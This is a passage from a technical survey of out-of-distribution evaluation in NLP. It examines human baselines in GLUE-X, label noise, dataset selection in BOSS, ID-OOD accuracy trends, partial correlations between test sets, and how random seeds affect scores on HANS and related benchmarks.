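Human scores can serve as a reference even for a test set with no training data. Yang and colleagues report that human performance fell 7.0 points, from 87.10 on GLUE to 80.14 on GLUE-X. Their best model, ELECTRA-large, fell 14.6 points, from 89.18 to 74.62, which took it from above the human score to below it. At first sight, about half of the model's drop reflects harder tests and the rest a failure to generalise.

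Yang and colleagues followed a fairly careful procedure for the OOD part of this comparison. They recruited annotators through a crowdsourcing company. Every annotator had either an undergraduate degree in English or a doctorate from an English-speaking country. Ten people labelled each SICK example and two labelled each example from the other datasets. After a trial phase, the researchers set a minimum level of agreement for each task. The average agreement was 0.857.

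The human scores themselves are less reliable, because the paper contains two versions of them. They differ for three tasks.

| Trained on | Human OOD score, main results | Human OOD score, appendix | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 86.53 | 83.47 | 81.52 |
| MRPC | 79.31 | 84.70 | 72.66 |
| QQP | 78.46 | 85.43 | 77.24 |
| Average over all eight tasks | 80.14 | 81.31 | 74.62 |

The appendix also prints an average of 80.14, but its scores average 81.31. The higher figure is consistent with the human score of 81.3% in the paper's introduction and the human lead of 6.69 points in its discussion. The scores in the main results give a lead of 5.52 points. According to a footnote, Yang and colleagues were still adjusting the human scores for these three tasks and would update them in the next version.

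People outperform the models on all three tasks in both versions, but the size of the lead varies a lot. On QQP, it is 1.2 points in one version, within the margin of error for 2,000 labelled examples, and 8.2 points in the other. CoLA alone contributes almost half of the average lead of 5.52 points.

The human ID score of 87.10 has a different weakness, which is that Yang and colleagues don't explain where it comes from. It matches the GLUE average of 87.1 that Nangia and Bowman (2019) reported in *Human vs. Muppet*. If that is the source, the human drop compares two different groups of people. Nangia and Bowman used non-experts, who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, and averaged all nine GLUE tasks instead of the eight in GLUE-X. Annotators with English degrees might have done better on the original data, which would make the true human drop larger than 7 points.

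Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative because their annotators had little training, and training strongly affects human scores. For *SuperGLUE* (2019), the more difficult successor to GLUE, crowdworkers first practised on examples and checked each answer against the correct label. Only those who did at least as well as the median worker could continue. The researchers then took a majority vote of five workers. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, so the gain will usually be smaller, but a voted score still doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

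Some human scores also come from very few examples. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that human baselines are unreliable and describes SuperGLUE human scores based on 100 test examples per task. At 90% accuracy, a sample of that size has a 95% margin of error of almost 6 points either way, which is larger than the human lead in GLUE-X's main results.

The smaller human drop is only weak evidence that people generalise better, because people get much less training on the original dataset. Fine-tuning on MNLI's 393,000 examples teaches a model many of the annotators' conventions, including some that no instructions mention. A person who sees a few examples hardly learns these conventions, so their accuracy should suffer less when the conventions change. Scores on the OOD data are easier to compare because neither people nor models have trained on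 those datasets, although the models are still more influenced by the original one.

Models can score higher than humans on these test sets. On the sentiment datasets in GLUE-X, ELECTRA-large scored 94.67% and people scored 92.36%. Labels for Amazon reviews, for example, come from customers' star ratings, and a customer may write a lukewarm review and still give five stars, so people who read only the text can't always recover the label. A model that has seen many reviews may guess it more accurately without understanding the reviews any better.

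### Wrong labels and different rules

If a test set contains wrong labels, even a perfect model can't get full marks. Suppose there are two labels, a model gives the right answer with probability a, and a share e of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors. Its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

Measured accuracy counts right answers with correct labels plus wrong answers that happen to match wrong labels. For a model that is right 95% of the time, it is 93.2% if 2% of the labels are wrong and 86.0% if 10% are. Moving from the cleaner dataset to the noisier one would therefore produce a source drop of more than 7 points even if the model's answers were just as good. Random label errors don't inflate the target drop, because they lower the target-trained model's measured accuracy in the same way.

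Rounding can create similar errors even when the annotators are careful. Each SICK rating that GLUE-X rounds is an average over only ten people. Suppose a pair's rating would average 2.4 over a very large number of people. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 (an invented but plausible figure), the average of ten people will be above 2.5 about a third of the time, and the pair will be labelled 3 instead of 2. No model can predict which side of 2.5 a particular group's average will fall on.

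Accuracy can also drop because two datasets follow different labelling rules. Take the premise "A man is playing the guitar in Lyon" and the hypothesis "A man is playing the guitar in Porto". If annotators must assume that both sentences describe the same event, this is a contradiction. Otherwise it is neutral, because there could be two men. A model that has learned the first rule perfectly will get every such pair wrong on a dataset that uses the second. If these pairs make up 10% of that dataset, the model can't score above 90%, while a model trained on data labelled with the second rule can reach 100%.

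Unlike random errors, different annotation rules therefore raise the target drop as well as the source drop. This is a good reason to compare domains labelled under the same guidelines, as Calderon and colleagues did, but doing so limits what their results show about the many OOD tests that pair datasets from separate annotation projects. Difficulty may explain a smaller part of the drop in those tests.

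The table below shows how the main causes of a low score affect each measure, assuming a human test like GLUE-X's, where people learn the task from the source dataset.

| Cause | Raises the source drop? | Raises the target drop? | Raises the human drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target texts are harder for everyone | Yes | Not by itself | Yes |
| The target has more random label errors | Yes | No | Yes |
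| The target uses a different labelling rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people have learned the source's rule |
| The target has artefacts of its own | No | Yes | No |
| The model uses a shortcut that fails on the target | Yes | Yes | No |

The best evidence that a shortcut is failing is therefore a large source drop, a large target drop and good human performance. BERT's results on HANS fit this pattern if we measure human performance by the three linguists, who averaged 97%. They fit it less well if we use the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average was lower, but still far above BERT's score on the pairs where the shortcut fails.

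### Test sets chosen for their difficulty

The average drop in accuracy also depends on which datasets a benchmark includes. Yuan and colleagues chose OOD datasets for BOSS partly because a model trained on the ID data did badly on them. Their sentiment results, all from one T5 model trained on Amazon reviews, show how strongly the choice of datasets affects the average.

| Datasets | T5's scores | Average | Change from 90.94% on Amazon |
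|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for BOSS: DynaSent, SemEval, SST | 47.38, 49.90, 75.16 | 57.5 | −33.5 |
| Left out: DSC, IMDb, Yelp | 95.63, 92.69, 89.25 | 92.5 | +1.6 |
| All six | | 75.0 | −15.9 |

The model was slightly more accurate on average on the datasets left out than on its own test set. DSC and IMDb have only two labels, which makes them easier, but Yelp has three and the model lost less than 2 points there. The average for the three chosen datasets is therefore not a usable estimate of how much accuracy a sentiment model typically loses on new text.

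Yuan and colleagues instead wanted BOSS to remain useful as models improved. They argue that the shifts in earlier benchmarks were too easy, which could make models seem more robust than they are. A benchmark on which models already do well also leaves little room to measure progress. Difficult datasets are a sensible choice for comparing models or training methods, as long as readers don't take the average drop as typical.

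Drops in NLI accuracy vary widely between studies. Large models lost about 1.5 points between MNLI genres in Calderon and colleagues' study. The T5 model used for BOSS scored between 36% and 63% on the suite's three NLI datasets. Those scores are roughly 25 to 53 points below the 88.83% that T5-large scored on MNLI in GLUE-X. Neither the MNLI genres nor the BOSS datasets are a random sample of the text that a deployed model might receive.

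Choosing datasets by their source drop also favours those that are hard for any reason, including wrong labels and unusual labelling rules. The target drop would at least remove the effects of random label errors and of texts that are hard for every model. For sentiment, Yuan and colleagues already had the data to calculate it, since DynaSent has about 94,000 training examples, SemEval 6,000 and SST 4,000. A researcher could train T5 on 4,000 examples from each candidate dataset and from Amazon, and compare the results. If a model trained on SemEval also got only about half of the tweets right, the Amazon model's low score would reflect how hard the tweets are to classify rather than a failure to generalise.

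## Does accuracy on one test set predict accuracy on another?

A large drop in accuracy on OOD data matters less for choosing between models if their ranking stays the same, because researchers can then find the best one with ID data alone. Even if ID accuracy is a poor guide, one OOD test set might be enough, as long as models that do well on it also do well on other OOD test sets. Researchers have tested both ideas, and the results depend on the datasets and models compared.

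### The linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy

The best-known evidence that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy comes from image classification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on its own dataset and on a shifted one, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a line. Across 1,060 models, for example, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, explained 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set collected in much the same way. The models were less accurate on the newer set, but by a predictable amount. According to Miller and colleagues, new test sets for SQuAD had shown a similar regularity, so the trend isn't confined to images.

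The line is straight only on a transformed scale. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, stretches the scale near 0% and 100% by converting a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The trend is then

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = m × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + c,

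where the slope m and the constant c depend on the two datasets. Training a model for longer, giving it more data from the same source or changing its size moved it along the line but not off it. Pretraining had mixed effects. Pretrained models stayed on the line for CIFAR-10.2 and for satellite images, but followed a different line for wildlife photos from camera traps.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why such a line might appear. Each class is a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost unrelated to anything a classifier has learned, so the shift affects all classifiers in much the same way. This argument fails if someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the models, or if the pretraining data contain information about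 it. Both are common in language research, where researchers use adversarial test sets and pretraining covers much of the web.

The trend also had exceptions among image datasets. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital.

### Effective robustness

Where a trend exists, researchers can ask whether a model does better on OOD data than its ID accuracy would predict. Effective robustness is the difference:

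effective robustness = OOD accuracy − Φ(m × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + c).

Φ converts the prediction back into a percentage. The table shows four invented models and a trend with m = 0.8 and c = −0.3.

| Model | ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | Source drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 15.0 | 0 |
| B | 97.7 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 7.4 | 0 |
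| C | 84.1 | 69.1 | 75.0 | 9.1 | +5.9 |
| D | 93.3 | 81.6 | 80.0 | 13.3 | −1.6 |

Model B's source drop is half of A's, but both models lie on the line, so B's smaller drop goes with its higher accuracy on the original task. C has the same ID accuracy as A but loses much less, so something about C helps specifically with the shift. D would still be the better choice for the new data because its OOD accuracy is 5 points higher than C's. Effective robustness helps judge whether a training method does more than raise accuracy in general. Its value depends on which models are used to define the line, and it means little when the points don't fall close to a line.

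### When better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy

A positive trend isn't guaranteed. Suppose a shortcut gives the right label for 90% of ID examples but only 30% of OOD examples, while a sound rule is right with probability r on both. A model that uses the shortcut for a share s of the examples and the sound rule for the rest scores

ID accuracy = 0.9s + r(1 − s)

OOD accuracy = 0.3s + r(1 − s).

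If the sound rule's accuracy r is 80% and shortcut use s rises from 0 to 0.5 across models, ID accuracy rises from 80% to 85% while OOD accuracy falls from 80% to 55%. If instead every model has s = 0.5 and r rises from 70% to 90%, both accuracies rise by 10 points. The same two datasets can therefore produce a positive or a negative relation, depending on whether the models differ mainly in how good their sound rule is or in how much they use the shortcut.

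Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed negative relations between ID and OOD accuracy because of the models they sampled. They took ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their seed, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs. Among versions of the same network, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose in nearly all cases, although ID accuracy varied little. The pattern became obvious when they added classifiers that were each trained to rely on different features. OOD accuracy then rose with ID accuracy up to a point and fell afterwards. When they kept only the ordinary versions trained for ten epochs and pooled all ten networks, the points formed a vertical line and the negative relation was no longer visible.

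Teney and colleagues found negative relations of varying strength on four of five further datasets. Their evidence for NLI is thinner. They re-examined results that Gokhale and colleagues published in 2022 and found a negative relation on three NLI benchmarks with severe shifts, but a positive one in question answering, where the shifts were milder. They suggest that the size of the shift explains the difference. Under a mild shift, most of what a model has learned stays useful. Under a larger one, more of the features it relies on become misleading, and under an extreme one no model does well. They describe this ordering as informal, and its weakness is that there is no agreed measure of how large a shift is.

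A positive trend may also reflect how researchers build OOD test sets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that popular OOD datasets show this trend because they leave out the changes in spurious correlations that would hurt a model. In the work on aggregation discussed earlier, Salaudeen and colleagues found OOD datasets where the trend holds overall but fails on coherent groups of examples. If they are right, a positive trend is poor evidence that shortcuts do no harm.

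Wrong labels may also contribute. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data and task-irrelevant features together can be enough to make the relation negative. Crowdsourced language datasets usually contain some wrong labels, so this could affect them too.

### ID and OOD scores in GLUE-X

Yang and colleagues compared the ID and OOD scores of 19 fine-tuned models and found a roughly linear relation on most GLUE tasks. In the main text, they report an inverse relation for MRPC and suggest that a limited number of test samples could be the cause. In the appendix, however, they describe the relation as extremely weak for both MRPC and QQP. We can check these descriptions by calculating Pearson's correlation r from their published scores. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling line, and around 0 if there is no linear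 relation.

| Task | r between ID and OOD score | Range of ID scores | Range of OOD scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.98 | 81.9–89.5 | 69.7–77.6 |
| RTE | 0.95 | 65.3–89.9 | 58.8–81.5 |
| STS-B | 0.95 | 82.3–88.1 | 66.2–81.1 |
| QNLI | 0.92 | 88.7–94.3 | 74.3–81.7 |
| CoLA | 0.88 | 43.9–74.3 | 10.2–37.9 |
| SST-2 | 0.85 | 90.9–97.3 | 82.5–94.7 |
| QQP | 0.71 | 88.6–90.6 | 64.8–77.2 |
| MRPC | 0.60 | 84.5–92.6 | 57.8–72.7 |

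The relation is weakest for MRPC, but it is still positive, so the published scores don't support the claim of an inverse relation. The ID scores come from MRPC's validation set, which has only about 400 examples. At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points, and 15 of the 19 models have ID scores within 3.5 points of each other, so noise in the ID scores alone would weaken the correlation.

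The three T5 models weaken the correlation further, and without them r rises to 0.70. Their OOD scores lie 5 to 8 points above a straight line fitted to all 19 models. Earlier training on the test task is a simpler explanation for this gap than effective robustness. T5's developers mixed labelled GLUE data into its pretraining, including QQP, which is one of the two OOD test sets for MRPC.

A high correlation across all 19 models can also help little in choosing between two good ones. On QQP, T5-base and XLNet-large both have an ID score of 90.06, but their OOD scores are 73.20 and 65.25. The models range from DistilBERT to ELECTRA-large, and much of the correlation arises because better pretrained models do better on both kinds of test. For MNLI, r is high partly because the OOD score includes the mismatched section, which is very similar to the ID data.

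### Four patterns in BOSS

Yuan and colleagues varied their models' performance by changing model size and the number of training steps, training examples and trainable weights. They then plotted ID against OOD scores for each pair of datasets in BOSS and proposed an explanation for each pattern.

| Pattern | Where it occurs | Conjectured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight rising line | Sentiment, named-entity recognition, most toxic comment detection | What models learn about the task carries over |
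| Slow rise, then a steep one | Question answering, for example SQuAD to AdvQA | Models learn spurious correlations first and the task itself later |
| V-shape, first falling and then rising | Mainly NLI, for example MNLI to ANLI | Middling models get better at detecting word overlap, and stronger ones learn to ignore it |
| Falling lines | Civil Comments to AdvCivil (toxic comments) | Models rely more on spurious correlations, which the adversarial changes remove |

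These explanations are plausible, but Yuan and colleagues did not test them. One test would be to measure how much the models rely on word overlap at different points of the V. At least two of the patterns could have simpler causes.

The bend in the question answering results may come partly from the scale, because Yuan and colleagues plotted ordinary scores without the probit transform. Suppose the relation is straight on probit axes, with m = 1 and c = −1.5. A model that improves from 20% to 50% on ID data gains only 6 points on OOD data, from 1% to 7%. Going from 50% to 80% adds another 19 points, and going from 80% to 93% adds 23 more. On ordinary axes, this would look like a slow start followed by a steep rise, without any change in what the model learns.

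A change in label frequencies can explain a falling line, though a change of scale can't. BOSS also includes results for larger models that received only instructions or a few examples. T0-3B scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B scored 89.7% and 20.2%. The two models' scores add up to about 100% on each dataset, as we would expect if T0-3B nearly always answered "toxic" and LLaMA-7B almost never did. If so, about 10% of the comments in Civil Comments are toxic, compared with about 80% in AdvCivil. A model that learns to answer "toxic" less often will then gain accuracy on the first dataset and lose it on the second, whether or not it uses any shortcut. Label frequencies can't be the whole explanation, though, because the fully trained T5 model scored 87.2% on Civil Comments and 57.5% on AdvCivil, far more than the 22% or so that we would expect from label frequencies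 alone.

The V-shape for ANLI is small, with OOD scores running only from about 28% to 38%, on either side of the 33% expected from guessing. The low point may reflect ANLI's adversarial collection, in which people wrote examples to fool particular models. A model that has become similar to those models should score below chance, while a much weaker one would guess. This too is a conjecture, but it fits the theory of Miller and colleagues, in which the linear trend can break down when someone chooses the shift to defeat particular models.

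### Partial correlation between OOD scores

Two OOD scores can rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task in general. To find out whether they have anything more in common, Boglioni and colleagues used partial correlation, which removes the part of each OOD score that ID accuracy predicts. They saved several checkpoints during each fine-tuning run, and calculated the partial correlation in three steps:

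1. For each OOD dataset, fit a curve that predicts a checkpoint's OOD score from its ID score.
2. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one. The difference, called the residual, shows how much better or worse the checkpoint did than its ID score would suggest.
3. Correlate the residuals for one OOD dataset with those for another.

A small invented example with five checkpoints and straight-line predictions shows how much difference this can make.

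| Checkpoint | ID score | Score on A | Predicted | Residual | Score on B | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 56 | 55 | +1 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| 2 | 65 | 56 | 58 | −2 | 55 | 54 | +1 |
| 3 | 70 | 61 | 61 | 0 | 56 | 58 | −2 |
| 4 | 75 | 66 | 64 | +2 | 59 | 62 | −3 |
| 5 | 80 | 66 | 67 | −1 | 69 | 66 | +3 |

Checkpoints that score higher on A also tend to score higher on B, with a correlation of 0.81 between the raw scores. But after accounting for ID score, checkpoints that do better than expected on A tend to do worse than expected on B, with a correlation of −0.65 between the residuals.

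Boglioni and colleagues applied this method to four sizes of OPT and three of OLMo2, two families of language models. They fine-tuned each model on 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, in three independent runs, and tested it on seven other NLI datasets. They removed the neutral examples, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Most of their results use a flexible curve in the first step, but using a straight line instead made little difference.

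Partial correlations between accuracies on different OOD datasets showed no consistent pattern. The same two datasets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations didn't become stronger in larger models, and training on MNLI or on SNLI gave broadly similar results.

The accuracies show why a single OOD score can mislead. The table compares the largest model from each family after training on SNLI.

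| Model | SNLI (ID) | MNLI | SciTail | RTE | HANS | ANLI | WNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 70.7 | 58.8 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 73.9 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B does well on MNLI but no better than guessing on PAWS, so testing it only on MNLI would overstate how well it generalises. Whether OPT or OLMo2 scores higher also depends on the test set. OPT is 16 points ahead on SciTail, OLMo2 is 20 points ahead on PAWS, and they are almost equal on RTE.

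### How much the missing pattern can show

The case for using several OOD datasets is strong, but the evidence about partial correlations is weaker. At the checkpoints with the best ID scores, all four OPT models scored between 46% and 53% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, whichever dataset they had trained on. If a score stays close to chance throughout training, its residuals are mostly noise and can't correlate consistently with anything. At least one of these three datasets appears in 15 of the 21 possible pairs, so we should partly expect the lack of a clear pattern for OPT.

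Some of the models had barely learned the original task. OLMo2 13B reached only 61.2% on MNLI after training on 128 MNLI examples, so we can't learn much from it about generalisation. Successive checkpoints from the same run also resemble one another, and OPT's scores oscillate during training. With only three runs per model, the sign of an individual correlation could easily be due to chance.

Removing the neutral examples creates another problem because "No" then always means a contradiction in the training data. In HANS and RTE, "not entailment" includes neutral pairs too, and the labels don't separate these from contradictions. A checkpoint that answers "No" more often could do better on several OOD datasets at once, or better on one and worse on another, depending on their mix of labels. Some of the partial correlations may reflect this tendency more than the ability to generalise.

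The training method also differs from ordinary fine-tuning on a full dataset. Boglioni and colleagues used LoRA, which adds small matrices to the network and trains only those. The models answered with the word "Yes" or "No" instead of using a new classifier head. It is still an open question whether the results hold for a classifier trained on all of MNLI, or for tasks other than NLI.

### Comparing rankings of models

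Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, compared different models instead of checkpoints of one model. Their work concerns compositional generalisation, although Boglioni and colleagues describe it as a study of NLI. Compositional generalisation is the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, a model that has learned "jump" and "walk twice" should also understand "jump twice". Sun and colleagues made 18 training and test splits from four datasets in which a model translates a sentence into a formal command or query. They ranked six models on each split and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ.

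The average τ between the model rankings on two splits was 0.22. Six models form 15 pairs, so two typical splits put about nine pairs in the same order and six in the opposite order. Randomness explains only part of this disagreement, since rankings on the same split with different seeds had an average τ of 0.76. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7. Surprisingly, several of these ten included an ordinary random split. For example, the ranking on a random split of GeoQuery, a set of questions about geography, had a τ of 0.84 with the ranking on a compositional split of another dataset, Spider.

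Splits said to test the same kind of generalisation did not always agree. Four of them tested models on longer examples than those in training, yet the average τ between them was only 0.16. Agreement was much higher between splits of the two datasets written by people (0.54) than between splits of the two generated by rules (0.22). This gives some reason to expect better agreement among ordinary NLI datasets than among template-based ones such as HANS, although NLI is a very different task.

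Sun and colleagues measured whether two test sets would lead a researcher to choose the same model. They did not control for ID accuracy or the quality of the pretrained models, which would normally push the rankings towards agreement, so the low τ is more striking. Partial correlation removes these influences, but it only describes changes within one model's training, so it can't show which of two different models will do better on new data.

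We can also rank the seven models that Boglioni and colleagues trained on SNLI, which gives 21 pairs of models.

| Two test sets | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in the opposite order | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) and MNLI | 19 | 2 | 0.81 |
| HANS and PAWS | 17 | 4 | 0.62 |
| MNLI and PAWS | 9 | 12 | −0.14 |

For these models, ID accuracy predicts accuracy on MNLI well, and MNLI resembles SNLI. Accuracy on MNLI barely predicts accuracy on PAWS, but accuracy on HANS, the other word-overlap test, predicts it much better. Seven models from two families are too few to draw a firm conclusion, especially since OLMo2 does better than OPT on PAWS at every size. Still, the result suggests choosing OOD test sets that differ in the shortcuts they expose, because a second set of the same kind may add little.

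## How much do the results depend on the random seed, the checkpoint and the tuning?

A ranking of models means little if training the same models again could reverse it. A number called the seed determines the random choices in fine-tuning, including the initial weights of the classifier head and the order of the training examples. Changing the seed usually changes accuracy on a large in-distribution test set by about a point or less, but it can change accuracy on parts of a challenge set by more than 60 points.

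### One hundred runs of the same BERT model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each time. The runs differed only in the head's initial weights and the order of the training examples. McCoy et al. tested all 100 models on MNLI's matched development set and on HANS, the challenge set for word-overlap shortcuts.

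| Test examples | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | below 0.5 |
| HANS entailments, lexical overlap | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 |
| HANS non-entailments, subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| HANS non-entailments, constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |
| HANS non-entailments, lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Lexical overlap: subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
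| Lexical overlap: prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Lexical overlap: passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

The MNLI scores alone give no reason to prefer one of these models to another. Yet some of them always accepted inferences such as "The doctor visited the lawyer, so the lawyer visited the doctor", while the best rejected such inferences 66% of the time. BERT's 0% on these pairs in the original HANS study is at the bottom of the range, so a run with another seed could have scored much higher. The study's main conclusion still holds, because even the best run got only 55% of the lexical-overlap non-entailments right, where guessing would give 50%, and no run got more than 4% of the passives.

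An overall HANS score hides most of this variation. Lexical-overlap non-entailments make up a sixth of HANS, so a model that gets 55% of them right instead of 5% gains only about 8 points overall.

### Why equal ID scores leave OOD behaviour open

On average, two of the 100 models disagreed on 6.9% of the MNLI development set, or about 680 of 9,815 examples, but these disagreements mostly cancelled out in the scores. If each disagreement is equally likely to favour either model, the two scores will typically differ by about √680 ≈ 26 examples, or 0.27 points, which fits the narrow range of MNLI scores. On HANS, the disagreements don't cancel out, because a model that misjudges one swapped sentence tends to misjudge many others.

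An ID test can't show this weakness clearly, because so few MNLI examples contradict the lexical overlap rule that getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by only about 0.07 points. The models' training losses barely differ either. If one model gives the correct label a probability of 90% on these rare examples and another gives it 10%, their losses on each example are 0.11 and 2.30, but averaged over the whole training set the difference is only about 0.0015. Researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on ID data but behave differently elsewhere. The term became common after *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020).

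McCoy and colleagues think their results vary because training can end in any of many local minima, where no small change to the weights would lower the loss further. In their view, BERT has no built-in preference among these minima, so the initial weights and the order of the data determine which one it reaches. To reduce the variation, they suggest models with stronger built-in preferences, or training data that cover more grammatical constructions.

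This is plausible, but they didn't examine the minima directly, and three epochs may not have been enough to reach a minimum. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth epoch. Some of the spread could therefore come from some runs having learned more than others from the rare examples when training stopped.

### Why a larger test set doesn't help

A score also depends on which examples are in the test set. The standard error from the first section, √(p(1 − p)/n), estimates this variation. At 70% accuracy on RTE's validation set, which has 277 examples, the standard error is 2.8 points and the 95% margin is ±5.4 points. At 84% on MNLI's development set, the standard error is 0.4 points and the margin is ±0.7.

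The table compares this error with the variation between seeds. The figures for COPA (identifying the cause or effect of an event) and HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) come from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* by Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024). They pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their initial weights.

| Test set | Examples | Mean accuracy | Standard error from the choice of examples | Standard deviation between seeds |
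|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 78.8% | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| MNLI development set | 9,815 | 84% | 0.4 | below 0.5 |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 1,000 | 19% | 1.2 | 17 |

The choice of examples matters more than the seed on COPA and HellaSwag, but on the swapped sentences in HANS the seed matters about 14 times as much as the choice of examples. A paper that reports only the usual margin of error for HANS therefore leaves out nearly all of the uncertainty about what another training run would score.

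Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trace the instability of such test sets mainly to high correlations between their examples. If every example has the same chance p of a correct answer, and the answers to any two examples have a correlation ρ across training runs, then the variance of accuracy between runs is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

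With ρ = 0, this variance is the square of the ordinary standard error and shrinks towards zero as n grows. With a positive ρ, it shrinks only to p(1 − p)ρ. A standard deviation of 17 points at 19% accuracy implies a ρ of about 0.19. Accuracy on the 1,000 swapped sentences then varies between runs about as much as accuracy on five independent examples would. Testing on another 100,000 sentences from the same template would measure one model's accuracy very precisely, but it wouldn't show how accurate a model fine-tuned with another seed would be.

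### The pretraining seed

All 100 BERT models started from the same pretrained weights. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the results would vary more if the pretraining were repeated too. Testing this takes a lot of computation, so Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 BERT models pretrained with different initial weights and data orders. Each took about four and a half days to pretrain on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Other researchers can use these models to check whether a finding applies to BERT's training method in general or only to the one set of weights that most studies had used.

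Their main example concerns gender bias in coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. They kept each of 25 pretrained models fixed and trained five small classifiers on top of it with different seeds. Accuracy hardly varied between the pretrained models, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points. However, the correlation between a model's gender preferences for 60 occupations and the actual shares of men and women in those jobs ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, and much of this variation came from the pretraining seed. This isn't a GLUE task, but as in the HANS results, a measure of what the model relies on varied even though accuracy was stable.

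To account for both seeds and test examples, Sellam and colleagues use a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap. It works as follows:

1. Draw 25 pretraining seeds at random from the 25 available, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw a new test set of the original size from the test examples in the same way.
3. Calculate the average difference between two methods on this sample, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.

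The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the method expected to be better does worse. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing the gender bias, which gave average correlations of 0.256 and 0.192. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations and 0.132 when they resampled both. A researcher who ignored the small number of occupations would have reported a clear improvement that the full analysis doesn't support.

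Comparing methods in pairs can remove much of the noise. When Sellam and colleagues continued pretraining each of the 25 models on text with swapped pronouns, the range of bias afterwards overlapped with the range before. But the bias fell in most of the models, and the average reduction of 0.162 had a p-value of 0.001. Researchers can compare two fine-tuning methods in the same way by starting both from the same pretrained models.

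### The same instability in 2025 and 2026

Larger models haven't removed the problem. Boglioni and colleagues (discussed in the previous section) measured accuracy at successive checkpoints during fine-tuning. OPT's OOD accuracy rose and fell by large, mostly unpredictable amounts, while OLMo2's did not. Stopping OPT's training slightly earlier or later could therefore produce quite different OOD scores.

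Separate runs can disagree even when the training curve is smooth. After training on SNLI, the three runs of the largest OLMo2 model averaged 98.0% on SNLI with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 5.1 points on MNLI and 5.8 on SciTail. For the OPT model with 6.7 billion weights, it was 1.3 points on SNLI and 13.3 on SciTail. Each run used only 128 training examples, so fine-tuning on a full dataset may well be more stable.

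Full datasets don't guarantee stability either. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with three seeds and report a mean accuracy of 9.53% on HANS's lexical-overlap non-entailments, with a standard deviation of 9.78 points. Accuracy can't be negative, so the three scores must be very uneven. Scores of 2.0%, 6.0% and 20.6%, for example, would give almost exactly these figures. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the mean stretches from zero to about 34%, which includes the 28% average from the 100-run study. RoBERTa averaged 80.5% on the same examples, but its standard deviation was still 5.5 points.

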